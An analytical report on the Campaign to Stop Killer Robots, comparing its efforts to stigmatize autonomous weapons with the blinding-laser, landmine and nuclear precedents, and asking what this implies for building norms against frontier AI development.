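# The campaign against killer robots and what it predicts for norms against frontier AI

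## What the campaign wanted and how a weapon becomes stigmatized

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without a further human decision. UN documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), while opponents and newspapers mostly call them "killer robots". Since 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), has tried to make these weapons as unacceptable as landmines.

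The Campaign wants a treaty but does not have one. After a week of talks in Geneva in November 2026, governments agreed only to keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The Campaign also has goals beyond law, and the list in Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* opens with "social norms that reject autonomous killing by machine", in policing and border control as well as in war. A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour, whether or not it is law. Stigma is a shared judgment that a practice and those who engage in it are discreditable. The Campaign is betting that enough stigma can restrain even governments that never sign a treaty.

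### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, can take off, land and fly to a chosen point by itself, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because a person makes the final decision to fire. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and circles in the air until it finds a target. Its crew launches it toward an area where they expect enemy air defences. When its receiver picks up a radar signal, it dives into the transmitter and explodes. People choose the area and the kind of target, but no one approves the strike on that particular radar or checks whether the enemy has moved it next to a hospital since the launch.

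The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, distinguishes autonomous weapons by what their users know. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it says users will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where.

Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* describes several weapons that fall between the Reaper and the Harpy and are hard to classify. One developer of South Korean sentry guns recalled that the original version could fire automatically and that every customer asked for safeguards. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun on the border with North Korea, detects movement and alerts a command centre, where soldiers decide whether to shoot, but the need for their decision is a setting that can be changed. The Dutch navy's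 Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, can be set to different degrees of automation, and its operators leave more to the machine when they have less time to react. The Pentagon classes Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile as "semi-autonomous" because a person gives it its initial target, although it then flies for several hundred miles out of contact and identifies and attacks a ship by itself.

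So autonomy is a matter of degree on several scales. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* acknowledges that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but these work within limits on their type, their running time, the area they cover and their surroundings. A gun that fires at missiles over open sea for ten minutes and a drone that hunts people through a city for a week both fit the definition, but few of the objections to the drone apply to the gun.

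This helps to explain why governments took so long to agree on what they were discussing. As late as March 2026, the US Congressional Research Service (2026) found no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The US military defines them by the role of the human operator, not by how sophisticated the technology is. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group GGE on LAWS, describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if an operator sets the target parameters beforehand, so the definition covers the Harpy. The draft also leaves room to exclude certain types of system later.

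### How the Campaign began

In 2009 a handful of roboticists and philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to press for limits on military robots. They had expertise but very little reach until 2012, when Human Rights Watch took up the cause. That large organisation had already helped win bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. The campaign's coalition formed that October, and in November Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report on the dangers of "fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons the same month.

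The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) opens with the scene in Parliament Square, where a "friendly" human-shaped robot handed out bumper stickers. *Stopping the deployment of "killer robots"* (Hamer, 2013) records that the campaign called that day for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, to be written into a treaty and national laws.

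Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen find the choice of target puzzling, with reason. Campaigns of this kind usually need victims and a one-line message, but in 2013 there were no victims to photograph and the technology was complicated. The campaign also had no state sponsor to play the role Canada had played in the landmine campaign. Some respected humanitarians even thought that robots might reduce civilian deaths by removing human error. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* attributes the choice to professionals who move between the same disarmament organisations. When one campaign ends, they look for the next problem that fits their skills and contacts, and want to reach it first. That may well be how the issue was picked up, but it is little evidence of whether the issue deserved a campaign. The professionals did get early results, as states agreed within about six months of the launch to hold talks.

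Those talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The parties add protocols to it, each on one kind of weapon. Protocol IV, for instance, bans blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. But if a majority of the parties (65 or more) accept a written proposal, a negotiating conference must be held, as Stop Killer Robots reminded governments in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) before the November meeting.

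The coalition has grown from 180 organisations in 68 countries around 2021 to more than 300 in over 75 countries now. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021 and still sits on its steering committee, alongside Amnesty International, the roboticists' committee and others.

### The case against the weapons

The Campaign's legal argument starts from international humanitarian law, which requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to call off an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. Human Rights Watch doubts that anyone could program an autonomous weapon to make the second judgment, because the possible situations are endless and each one is different. It also sees a gap in accountability. A commander who deliberately used such a weapon to kill civilians would be guilty, but if the weapon did something nobody could foresee,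 the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer would probably all escape liability.

The part of this argument about distinction depends on the state of technology. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that machines react faster, aim better, and feel neither pain nor exhaustion. If software became reliably better than a frightened young soldier at telling civilians from combatants, that part would be much weaker, though the part about accountability would still hold.

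The argument from dignity holds that a machine wrongs any person it kills, soldier or civilian, because it cannot understand the value of the life it ends. This applies even to accurate and otherwise lawful killings, so the argument does not depend on error rates. People who do not share this intuition are hard to persuade, and the argument does not apply to a munition that destroys an empty radar truck.

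Another concern is an arms race. If one country acquires these weapons, others may feel obliged to follow. The weapons could spread to repressive governments and armed groups, and leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may go to war more readily. But the fear of falling behind that drives an arms race also makes each government reluctant to be the first to give the weapons up.

### From a ban to prohibitions and rules

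At first the Campaign wanted a complete ban. Human Rights Watch defended this partly by arguing that a complete prohibition is easier to enforce than partial rules and "creates greater stigma". Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), which first circulated in November 2019, instead proposed a treaty covering every weapon that picks its targets by sensor, with prohibitions for some and positive obligations for the others. In 2021 the Campaign also called for a ban on systems that target human beings, which Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) explains.

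Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* still calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, and all those that target people, even under human control. Other autonomous weapons, such as a munition that can only attack radars, would stay legal under rules on design and use.

The proposal's central idea is meaningful human control, which requires that a person understand and direct each use of force closely enough to answer for it. The user must understand the weapon and the place where it will operate well enough to predict what it will do. A weapon fails the test if nobody can limit where or how long it runs, or if its mission can change without human approval. The UN experts' draft of December 2025 used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead, but its practical measures are similar: limits on the types of target, the duration, the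 area and the number of attacks, and a way to switch the weapon off in time.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is not part of the Campaign, also supports the separate ban on targeting people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk striking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also keep autonomous weapons away from objects that are only sometimes military targets, such as a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning but may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon. Tanks, warships and military radars are different because they are military by nature. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is very nearly how the 1997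 landmine treaty defines an antipersonnel mine. This is an example of what scholars call grafting, in which advocates attach a new norm to one that people already accept.

The change of position made the Campaign's demand harder to explain, because a scheme that sorts weapons by degree of control is more complicated than a ban on all killer robots. By Human Rights Watch's own earlier reasoning, such a scheme should also produce less stigma. The ban on targeting people is a simple rule again, but in August 2026 both the Campaign and the ICRC were complaining that the UN experts' text did not contain that ban.

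### How stigma could restrain a state

The best-studied case is the atomic bomb. In 1945 about 86 percent of Americans surveyed approved of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in the 1950s American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traced how a taboo against using them first developed instead. A taboo, in this account, is an especially forceful norm that people associate with danger and with a clear line that nobody may cross.

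Stigmatizing a weapon begins with persuading people that it is a different kind of thing from the weapons it resembles. President Truman helped set atomic bombs apart by taking them out of the military's custody, and a UN commission helped in 1948 by defining "weapons of mass destruction". Campaigners then made the category shameful. After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, scientists, churches and peace groups spread the news about radioactive fallout, and people began to see the bomb as closer to poison gas than to a large explosive.

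Next, sympathetic governments adopt the campaigners' language. Non-nuclear states did so in UN resolutions year after year. The Soviet Union joined in out of self-interest, because the stigma hurt the United States more. Tannenwald counts such power politics among the ways norms grow.

Then the holdouts start to justify themselves. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, told colleagues in 1953 that they must somehow "remove the taboo", and he spent years arguing in public that small nuclear weapons were like any others. Eventually the practice hurts the reputation of even a state that has signed no agreement. By 1957 Dulles was warning that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, the world would see it as "a ruthless military power", as it had seen Germany.

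Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why nuclear weapons went unused. She does not deny that deterrence mattered, but points out that the nuclear stalemate began only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to form, and that Washington had opposed the taboo throughout. The most persuasive evidence is that Dulles and President Eisenhower, who did not share the taboo, complained in private that it constrained them. They had little reason to invent such complaints.

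But the case has limits as a model. The taboo covers use, and the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. Each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike also strengthened the taboo by making a later strike harder to justify. Autonomous weapons may never have such a period of non-use. The ICRC already describes them as a reality that is "spreading fast". Violations are also harder to detect. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a drone strike can leave the same wreckage whether a soldier ordered it or the drone's software triggered it.

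In 2017 campaigners deliberately tried to stigmatize nuclear weapons. That July, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession as well as use. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. Sauer and Reveraert (2018) explain in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty* that its backers hoped to make possession embarrassing and start arguments inside nuclear-armed democracies, so that domestic pressure would lead to disarmament. They did not expect the treaty to remove any warheads by itself.

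The sociologist Erving Goffman defined a stigma as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting", but it discredits only people who accept the standard behind it. Britain and France, for example, have long treated nuclear weapons as a mark of rank. Sauer and Reveraert list several ways a state can deflect the shame. It can avoid the subject or stay away from meetings. It can reject the label, as the United States, Britain and France did when they announced that they would never join the nuclear ban treaty. It can also claim a higher purpose, such as keeping the peace, or blame a dangerous neighbour, as India and Pakistan blame each other. Alternatively, a state can accept the judgment and change, as Germany did after 1945. But Germany had first lost a war, so its example shows little about whether shame alone can change a great power.

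### Five signs of stigma

This report uses the following five signs, each with a historical example, to judge whether a weapon has become stigmatized. No author cited here proposes them as a set.

1. Actors repeat the norm's language. At the 2010 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers that belong to it joined in expressing "deep concern" about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war. This is the cheapest sign. Russia's delegate, in the UN's machine-made transcript of a September 2026 meeting (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), called human control important and in the same speech saw no convincing case for new restrictions.
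2. Actors deny, hide or excuse the practice. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, although few experts doubt it. Armies keep secrets for ordinary reasons too, so silence alone proves little.
3. Violators pay a price. When a far-right party entered Austria's government in 2000, other Europeans answered with cultural boycotts and symbolic sanctions. Many Austrians resented this, the sanctions ended, and the party stayed in office, so a price can also backfire.
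4. Actors give up something valuable to comply. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, under heavy public pressure and at a time when their weapons designers wanted more tests.
5. The rule becomes binding law. In 1963 the same three governments agreed by treaty to end tests in the atmosphere, the first ban on testing a weapon in history.

The signs can appear in any order, and one can appear without the others. The 2017 nuclear treaty is binding law, but only for states that had no nuclear weapons to give up, so the significance of the fifth sign depends a good deal on which states have signed. The fourth sign can also mislead, since a government may drop a weapon because it is expensive or works badly.

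### Why compare it with frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term also covers the work of building stronger ones.

Some people now hope to make work on frontier AI unacceptable, and the campaign against killer robots is the closest precedent. In 2013 it too set out to stigmatize a technology before the worst harm had happened. The strongest military powers wanted the technology and feared that rivals would get it first, and no obvious threshold separated the acceptable version from the forbidden one. The Campaign has also had thirteen years, a standing UN forum and, by its own count, 130 countries that favour a binding treaty.

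The campaign against killer robots had an easier job in one respect than a campaign against frontier AI would. A weapon that picks its own victims repels many people when they first hear of it, unlike a general-purpose model that also writes code and helps with homework. If stigma has failed to constrain the powers that matter in the weapons case, that should lower expectations for frontier AI. Success with weapons would be weaker evidence that stigma can work for frontier AI.

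## The landmine and blinding-laser bans the campaign took as its models

The Campaign's founders had worked on earlier weapons bans. In *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Steve Goose, who ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch, names the campaigns against antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers as the Campaign's models. The landmine campaign took about five years to stigmatize a weapon that armies everywhere used. The laser ban was a smaller effort but in one way a closer model, because governments agreed to it before armies had put the weapon into general service. Human Rights Watch already cited the laser ban on the day it called for a ban on killer robots in November 2012, as Global Issues' *Rights Groups Call for Ban on Futuristic Killer Robots* (2012) records. The campaign for the 2008 cluster munitions ban largely repeated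 the landmine campaign, and even claimed that unexploded bomblets were "de facto landmines".

### Blinding lasers, 1995

Armies have long used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A strong beam can also destroy a tank's optical sensors and blind its crew. Some people favored using lasers this way because they thought blinding an enemy was kinder than killing him. When diplomats first discussed such weapons in the 1970s, they classed them as "future weapons" and considered napalm, which was already in use, far more pressing. Sweden and Switzerland revived the idea of a ban in 1986.

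The ICRC took up the cause in 1989 and over the next two years held four meetings of laser engineers, eye doctors, psychologists, officers and lawyers. The doctors explained that nobody could repair the damaged parts of the eye or replace them with a prosthesis. The meetings also produced an argument from self-interest, according to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*. The weapons would be light and easy to carry, and the ICRC later estimated that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Rich armies could therefore expect to have them to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years before their own soldiers were blinded too. Human Rights Watch believes this reasoning helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

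The campaign relied on publicity as well as experts. The ICRC ran a public campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. Human Rights Watch publicised American laser projects and, after its first report, found six more in US military laboratories. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, describes an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and instantly went blind. The ICRC counted him among the first known casualties of a blinding laser.

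The United States was then one of the ban's main opponents, and its military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding a soldier was legal. In 1995 it adopted a national policy against using blinding lasers and became a leading supporter of a ban. France and Germany wanted to outlaw the act of blinding, but the United States and Britain wanted to outlaw only weapons built to blind, so that accidental eye injuries from other lasers would stay legal. The American wording prevailed in a closed meeting. The CCW's first review conference adopted the ban as Protocol IV on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). According to an ICRC statement in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), this was the first time a weapon had been banned before it was deployed on the battlefield since governments outlawed exploding bullets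 in 1868.

The ban on blinding lasers is narrow. In the ICRC's summary, it covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, whether or not the victim wears glasses. Armies may still use lasers to aim, to dazzle people temporarily, and even to kill them. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the legal scholar Crootof calls the distinction between blinding and killing "morally bizarre" but explains it by noting that governments knew exactly how little they were giving up. A laser that only dazzles can often do the same job as one that blinds permanently.

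Crootof reports that by 2015 no party had broken the ban on blinding lasers and no state had used them in combat. Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma may have contributed to this, even among states that never joined. That is possible, but we cannot tell from this case, because the weapon had such good substitutes that armies might well have ignored it even without the stigma. The laser ban clearly shows only two of the five signs of stigma, the language and the binding law. Governments gave up something of little value, and the consequences for a violator are unknown because no one has violated the ban.

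### Landmines, 1997

Landmines were much harder to ban. People had thought them barbarous and cowardly when armies first laid them in the nineteenth century, but the objections faded, and by the 1980s a minefield was an ordinary way to protect a border or a camp. The CCW's original 1980 rules on mines were weak.

Three small organisations with experience in war zones started the movement against landmines, and in 1992 Human Rights Watch joined other groups in launching the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. More than a thousand organisations eventually took part. Their best evidence was field-hospital data on mine injuries, published by the ICRC and others, which showed for the first time how many people mines were maiming and in how many countries. Photographs of amputees showed the people behind the figures. The campaigners also counted the cost of clearing mines, the farmland people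 could not use and the years of medical care survivors needed. They presented civilians as the most likely victims, which the data did not support.

None of this would have persuaded a general who thought he needed mines, so the campaign also cited studies which found that mines had little offensive value and hardly any effect on how wars turned out. It compared mines with chemical weapons, which most governments already considered unacceptable, arguing that both kill indiscriminately and escape the user's control. It published lists of the governments that supported a ban and those that opposed it. Princess Diana publicly supported the cause. In 1997 campaigners put up a giant chair with a broken leg outside the UN in Geneva, where it still stands.

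According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, a 1995 conference had two main tasks, strengthening the rules on mines and considering a protocol on blinding lasers, and delegates completed only the second. The comparison is unusually clean because the governments, the forum and the consensus rule were the same for both. Mines had the louder media campaign and vastly more victims, but the conference banned only the lasers. Under a consensus rule, a ban can pass only if every major military power is willing to do without the weapon. The talks on mines eventually produced a distinction between "dumb" and "smart" mines, which fell far short of a ban.

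Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then moved the landmine negotiations out of the CCW. In the talks he launched in 1996, now called the Ottawa process, decisions needed only a two-thirds majority. Only governments that had endorsed the goal of a ban could vote, while the rest could attend as observers. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part, tried to weaken the text and did not sign. The others signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, 14 months after the talks began.

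The treaty has done a great deal without those powers. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), 94 parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and 32 have finished clearing their land. Production and trade have almost stopped, and some governments outside the treaty have changed their behaviour too. Governments have given up weapons they had bought and planned to use, which is the fourth sign of stigma, and they have done so on a large scale.

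But the landmine ban has weakened in the last two years. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, have withdrawn from the treaty. Ukraine suspended it in July 2025, which the Harvard clinic considers unlawful. All six cited national security. They had accepted the norm when they joined the treaty, but they left or suspended it when they judged that they might have to fight a larger army. They felt obliged to justify themselves, so the stigma has not vanished, but it was too weak to hold them to the ban under the kind of pressure that has surrounded autonomous weapons from the start.

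### How autonomous weapons compare

The differences are easiest to see side by side.

| | Blinding lasers | Antipersonnel landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear category | Yes: lasers designed to blind permanently | Yes: mines that go off when a person comes near or touches them | No: a function that software can add to many weapons |
| Characteristic injury | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | None |
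| Existing victims | Very few | Many, with hospital data and photographs | None documented in 2013; later cases are hard to verify |
| Breach of an accepted legal principle | Unnecessary suffering, though US lawyers disagreed | Distinction between soldiers and civilians | Disputed; human control is not yet an established legal principle |
| Military value | Low, with good substitutes | Real, but studies cast doubt on it | High: speed, and no need for a radio link |
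| Venue | CCW, by consensus | Began in the CCW, finished outside it by two-thirds vote | CCW, by consensus |

In 2015 Human Rights Watch told CCW delegates to treat the laser ban as a model and proposed finishing a treaty on killer robots within a year or two of starting negotiations. It warned that killer robots, like blinding lasers, could be cheap and spread to repressive governments and armed groups. It also relied on the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that protects people by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers them. The European Parliament had used that language against blinding lasers, and campaigners could use it against robots without first proving that robots broke an existing rule.

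Crootof published her reply the same month. She combined her own study of past weapons bans with that of another lawyer, Sean Watts, to list twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. It helps, for instance, if the weapon works badly, if armies have another way to get the same result, if they have not yet adopted it, and if outsiders can spot a violation. She found that only one of the twelve, a civil society campaign for the ban, clearly favoured banning autonomous weapons. The others were irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable. She thought the weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which people had tried and failed to ban.

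Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this. It conceded that lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, and it argued that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof answered that governments refuse to give up weapons that might transform warfare. Both can be right, since Human Rights Watch was arguing about how much the world needs a ban and Crootof about the chances of getting one. Eleven years without a treaty support her view of the chances. But her list rests on a small number of historical cases, and landmines were banned in 1997 despite failing at least one of its tests, since armies all over the world had adopted them long before.

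Rosert and Sauer, two German political scientists who want the Campaign to succeed, made a related criticism. Sauer belongs to the roboticists' committee that helped found the Campaign. Their *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* traces the charge that a weapon is "indiscriminate" from one campaign to the next. Campaigners made it against landmines, because they cannot tell a soldier from a child, then against cluster bombs, and from the earliest warnings onward against robots. In 2020 the two scholars compared the Campaign with the efforts against lasers and mines and concluded that it was copying methods that did not suit its subject.

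Their main point was that autonomy is a function, not a category of weapon. Soldiers can recognise a landmine, and governments can count and destroy their stocks, but autonomy is something a weapon's software lets it do, perhaps only for some tasks and some of the time. A drone could wait for its operator's order in the morning and choose its own target in the afternoon, after jamming has cut the radio link. Almost any weapon may soon be able to work this way, and nobody could tell by looking at it. Stigma works best when people can clearly separate shameful weapons from respectable ones, which is hard if the same machine may be either, depending on how it is operating.

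The wounds autonomous weapons cause do not strengthen the case for a ban either, because someone shot by an autonomous gun has an ordinary gunshot wound. An army could also use some of these weapons lawfully, for example against warships far from any civilians. The weapons do conflict with the idea that people must control their weapons, but this idea has a weaker basis in law than the principles behind the earlier bans.

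This may be too pessimistic about categories, because people can sometimes create them. "Weapons of mass destruction", which the UN commission defined in 1948, groups bombs, germs and gases that have little in common physically. The laser protocol also depends on something invisible, the purpose for which a laser was designed. But hardly anyone wanted to cheat on that protocol, so its vagueness has never mattered. When armies badly want a weapon, they can use any unclear phrase in a ban to evade it.

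### Three recommendations

Rosert and Sauer wanted the Campaign to argue first from dignity, which avoids two problems with the charge that robots cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Better software could eventually answer that charge, and the charge implies that killing soldiers by algorithm is acceptable as long as civilians are safe. Critics can object that a dead person does not care who made the decision. Rosert and Sauer reply that a machine denies its victims recognition as human beings, and that a society in which no soldier carries the burden of killing may lose its sense of its own moral limits. They answer the complaint that dignity is vague by saying that "civilian" and "proportionate" are vague too, and the law of war depends on both.

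Landmines are an awkward precedent for the argument from dignity. Mines also kill without anyone choosing the particular victim, yet the campaign against them won by showing injuries and said little about dignity. A principle that ignores consequences is also unlikely to persuade defence ministries, which think about little else. The campaign against blinding lasers could appeal to them by warning that their own troops would be blinded next. Some arms-control researchers would therefore start with the security argument that machines that fight faster than people can think make a crisis harder to stop, and that any lead in building them will be temporary. This argument is compatible with the one from dignity, but campaigners have put much less work into it.

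The next recommendation was to demand human control instead of a ban. A treaty would require people to keep meaningful control over weapons, so lawyers would no longer need a perfect definition of a killer robot. They would ask what the person in charge knew and was able to do. This is the most persuasive of the three proposals because it directly addresses the lack of a clear category of weapon to ban. But governments, which could not agree on what "autonomous" means, would still have to agree on what makes control "meaningful". A strict test might even rule out ordinary air strikes, since pilots often never see the targets that others have chosen for them.

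Finally, they advised the Campaign to stay in the CCW and contest the consensus rule. Consensus is a custom that the convention does not strictly require, so its members could in theory vote. Leaving had worked for mines because wide agreement on a ban already existed and Canada was ready to lead. In 2020 only 30 of the CCW's parties supported a ban on autonomous weapons, and no government had taken the lead as Canada had. The cluster munitions ban is a counterexample, since it had only 25 states behind it when Norway invited governments to leave the CCW. However, those 25 included several European countries, and support was growing quickly.

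Even if a majority had outvoted Russia in the CCW, the resulting protocol would have bound only the states that chose to join it. Russia could have stayed out, and would then have been as free to build the weapons as it would be under a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, like the Ottawa landmine ban.

### The "killer robots" label

The Campaign's name has had as much criticism as its strategy. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who had talked to the campaigners, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the name was chiefly a way to get into the newspapers, and she thought it had worked. Goose also says that Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, subtitled *The Case Against Killer Robots*, was widely covered and set off the first wide public debate on the subject. Within a year governments had discussed autonomous weapons in the UN Human Rights Council and agreed to hold talks in the CCW.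 But the name was not the only reason for this, because it arrived together with the backing of Human Rights Watch, which diplomats already knew and listened to.

In *When stigmatization does not work*, Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), security scholars in Prague, argue that the resulting stigma did more harm than good. They object to what they call over-securitization, though not to the Campaign's ethical goals. Over-securitization happens when activists present a problem as such an urgent threat, and so many people join in, that the public view of it no longer matches what a sober discussion among experts would support. Opponents can then easily attack that view.

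Part of the trouble, on this account, was that scientists, companies, UN officials, the Holy See and the press all took up the cause and each described it differently. The Dutch peace organisation PAX wrote that killer robots did not exist yet, while another campaigning website announced that they were already here, so it was unclear whether a ban would prevent a new weapon or abolish an existing one. Amnesty International defined killer robots as weapons that attack people, but Human Rights Watch's definition also covered a munition that destroys a radar. Some speakers treated artificial intelligence as essential to the definition, but the ICRC did not.

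The Campaign's own definition changed too. In 2013 it worried about weapons that "operate on their own without human supervision". By 2021 it described systems that, for some time after activation, can apply force to a target without further human approval. Solovyeva and Hynek admit that the later version is much closer to reality. But by then, governments that disliked the project had used the confusion. In 2017 Russia told the CCW's expert group that the lack of working samples was the main problem in the discussion. In 2018 China said that many countries believed no such weapons existed, and that talks should begin with their technical characteristics.

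Newspapers repeatedly illustrated their articles with the Terminator, the murderous android of the 1984 film and its sequels. The Campaign tried to stop this from the beginning. Its launch statement quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey as saying that killer robots were not "self-willed" machines of that kind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worked with the campaigners, asked journalists to drop the picture and said he had "failed miserably". Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, likewise found that most of the science-fiction framing came from the media and independent bloggers. But the campaigners had chosen the words "killer robots", which made such pictures predictable. In 2020 Christopher Ford, an American assistant secretary of state, mocked their "Skynet" imagery, named after the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the films, and asked "who wouldn't be opposed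 to them?" if that was what the phrase meant.

Russell also advised on *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short drama in which swarms of tiny drones with explosive charges recognise people's faces and kill them. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, was the driving force behind the film, which spread widely online. The drones look nothing like the Terminator. They are cheap, have no will of their own, and do what somebody has told them to do. Solovyeva and Hynek object that the film presents autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction. They think this attaches the horror of nuclear and chemical weapons to a technology whose effects depend heavily on how people use it. Their objection is fair for autonomous weapons as a whole, which include guns that shoot down missiles, but less fair for the drones in the film, because one person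 who could release ten thousand of them would have a weapon for killing crowds.

In 2013, Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans to test whether the label "killer robots" frightened the public or made people laugh at the issue. Half answered questions that described autonomous weapons in dry military language, and half answered questions about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". She reported on Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference, and that any difference was within the margin of error. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and most supported a campaign against them whether or not she called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

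Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then studied the influence of science fiction itself, as they describe in Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample got this list before the questions about autonomous weapons, so the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half got it afterwards. The researchers also varied the label again. Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more so if they had just gone through the list, but this held only for the most devoted fans. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

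So campaigners probably did not create the public's dislike of these weapons. But one reminder in a questionnaire is a weak influence compared with years of Terminator pictures, and nearly everyone in the comparison group had presumably grown up with the same films. The result for heavy viewers does not prove that films change minds either, because people who already worry about machines may watch more such films. The study also does not address the more serious charge. Solovyeva and Hynek worry chiefly about governments, which can find a phrase useful without being frightened or amused by it.

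Solovyeva and Hynek have thin evidence about governments, though. They show that American, Russian and Chinese officials took advantage of loose definitions and lurid images, but not that any of those governments would have accepted a treaty if the Campaign had spoken more soberly. The case of incendiary weapons suggests they would not have. A CCW protocol defines these weapons, they have caused terrible and recognisable injuries to many people, and no one associates them with science fiction. Yet Russia has blocked even discussion of that protocol, as the Harvard clinic notes. The earlier bans were also not quite as quick as Solovyeva and Hynek suggest when they put each at much less than a decade. Nine years passed between the Swedish and Swiss proposal on lasers and the protocol, and diplomats had first raised the matter in the 1970s.

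Their alternative is a more modest discussion among experts, aimed at what everyone can accept. The laser ban lends the proposal some support, since expert meetings helped make that ban possible. But the CCW's expert group has been discussing autonomous weapons this way since 2017, and demanding more technical clarity is also an effective way to avoid a decision.

One drawback of the label was that governments could accept the norm without giving anything up. In his joke, Ford was agreeing that a killer robot like those in films would be unacceptable, which was easy for an American official to say because his government was not building one. In 2018 Russia proposed defining fully autonomous weapons as those that work without any participation by an operator, which would exclude nearly everything an army is likely to buy. The more extreme the picture of the forbidden weapon, the easier it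 is for governments to condemn it and continue their own weapons programs. Such condemnation is a real example of the first sign of stigma, but it can have little effect on what governments build or buy.

### What the Campaign changed

The Campaign had begun to adopt one of the three recommendations before the two scholars published them. Its November 2019 treaty proposal included a duty to keep meaningful human control, and the scholars credited the Campaign for this. By November 2022, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was calling for a treaty to "prohibit & restrict" the weapons, in a post quoted by Common Dreams (2022).

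The Campaign partly followed the scholars' advice on dignity. It now wants a ban on weapons that target people, which would protect soldiers as well as civilians. Protecting soldiers is hard to justify if the only problem is that machines mistake them for civilians or civilians for them. The Campaign still uses the older argument about civilians too. It first did the opposite of what the scholars advised on the consensus rule. In 2022 Human Rights Watch proposed negotiations through the UN General Assembly or outside the UN, and Common Dreams quotes its researcher Bonnie Docherty on the "ample precedent" for such a move. The attempts to change venue have not produced a negotiation so far. In 2026 the Campaign appealed to the CCW's majority rule for calling a negotiating conference, which is close to the advice it had received six years earlier.

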